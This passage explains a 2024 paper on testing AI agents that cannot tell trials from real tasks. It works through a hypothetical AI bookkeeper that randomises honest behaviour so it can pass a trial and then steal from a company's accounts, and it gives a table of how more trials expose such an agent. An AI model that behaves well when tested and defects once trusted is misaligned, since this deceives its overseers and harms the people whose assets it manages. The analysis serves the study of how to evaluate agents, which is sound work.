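*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), considers someone who tests an AI agent before giving it a real task. The agent can't tell tests from the real task and remembers nothing of earlier occasions, so it has to use the same policy every time.

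Suppose an AI bookkeeper gets control of a company's accounts only if it behaves honestly in one trial. Stealing from the real accounts is worth 1 to it, managing them honestly is worth −1, and not getting them is worth 0. What it does in the trial has no value in itself. If it knew which occasion was the trial, it would behave honestly then and steal later. If it can't know, always stealing earns it nothing because it fails the trial, and always being honest earns it −1. It can do better by being honest with some probability p on each occasion. It then passes the trial with probability p and earns (1 − p) − p on average from the real accounts, so its expected payoff is

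p(1 − 2p).

This is highest at p = 1/4. The bookkeeper passes the trial a quarter of the time and then steals in three quarters of those cases, so theft occurs in about 19% of all cases instead of every one.

If the bookkeeper has to pass more trials, it is honest more often on each occasion but less likely to pass them all. The last column of the table is for an observer who starts out thinking that this bookkeeper and one with a fixed rule of honesty are equally likely.

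| Trials | Chance of honesty on each occasion | Chance of passing every trial | Observer's belief in the fixed rule after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 38% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

A clean record is strong evidence of motive here, unlike the record of the borrower who repays until the last few loans. Chen and colleagues prove that enough trials will almost certainly expose such an agent, even if it gets some clues about whether an occasion is real, as long as no clue rules out a trial. But exposing an agent takes more trials if it has more to gain. If stealing were worth 9 instead of 1, the bookkeeper would have about a 13% chance of passing ten trials.

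The example also assumes that the bookkeeper would rather have no accounts to manage than manage them honestly. Most self-interested agents in the earlier models, however, profit from honouring trust. Suppose the seller in the trust game, who gets 0.6 for honouring trust and 1 for betraying it, must pass one trial of this kind before meeting a real buyer. If he honours trust with probability p, his expected payoff is p(1 − 0.4p), which is highest when p = 1. He therefore honours trust every time, although he would have betrayed the buyer without the trial. The trial protects the buyer, but an observer can't infer the seller's motive from it, because a seller with a fixed rule of honesty would have behaved the same way.
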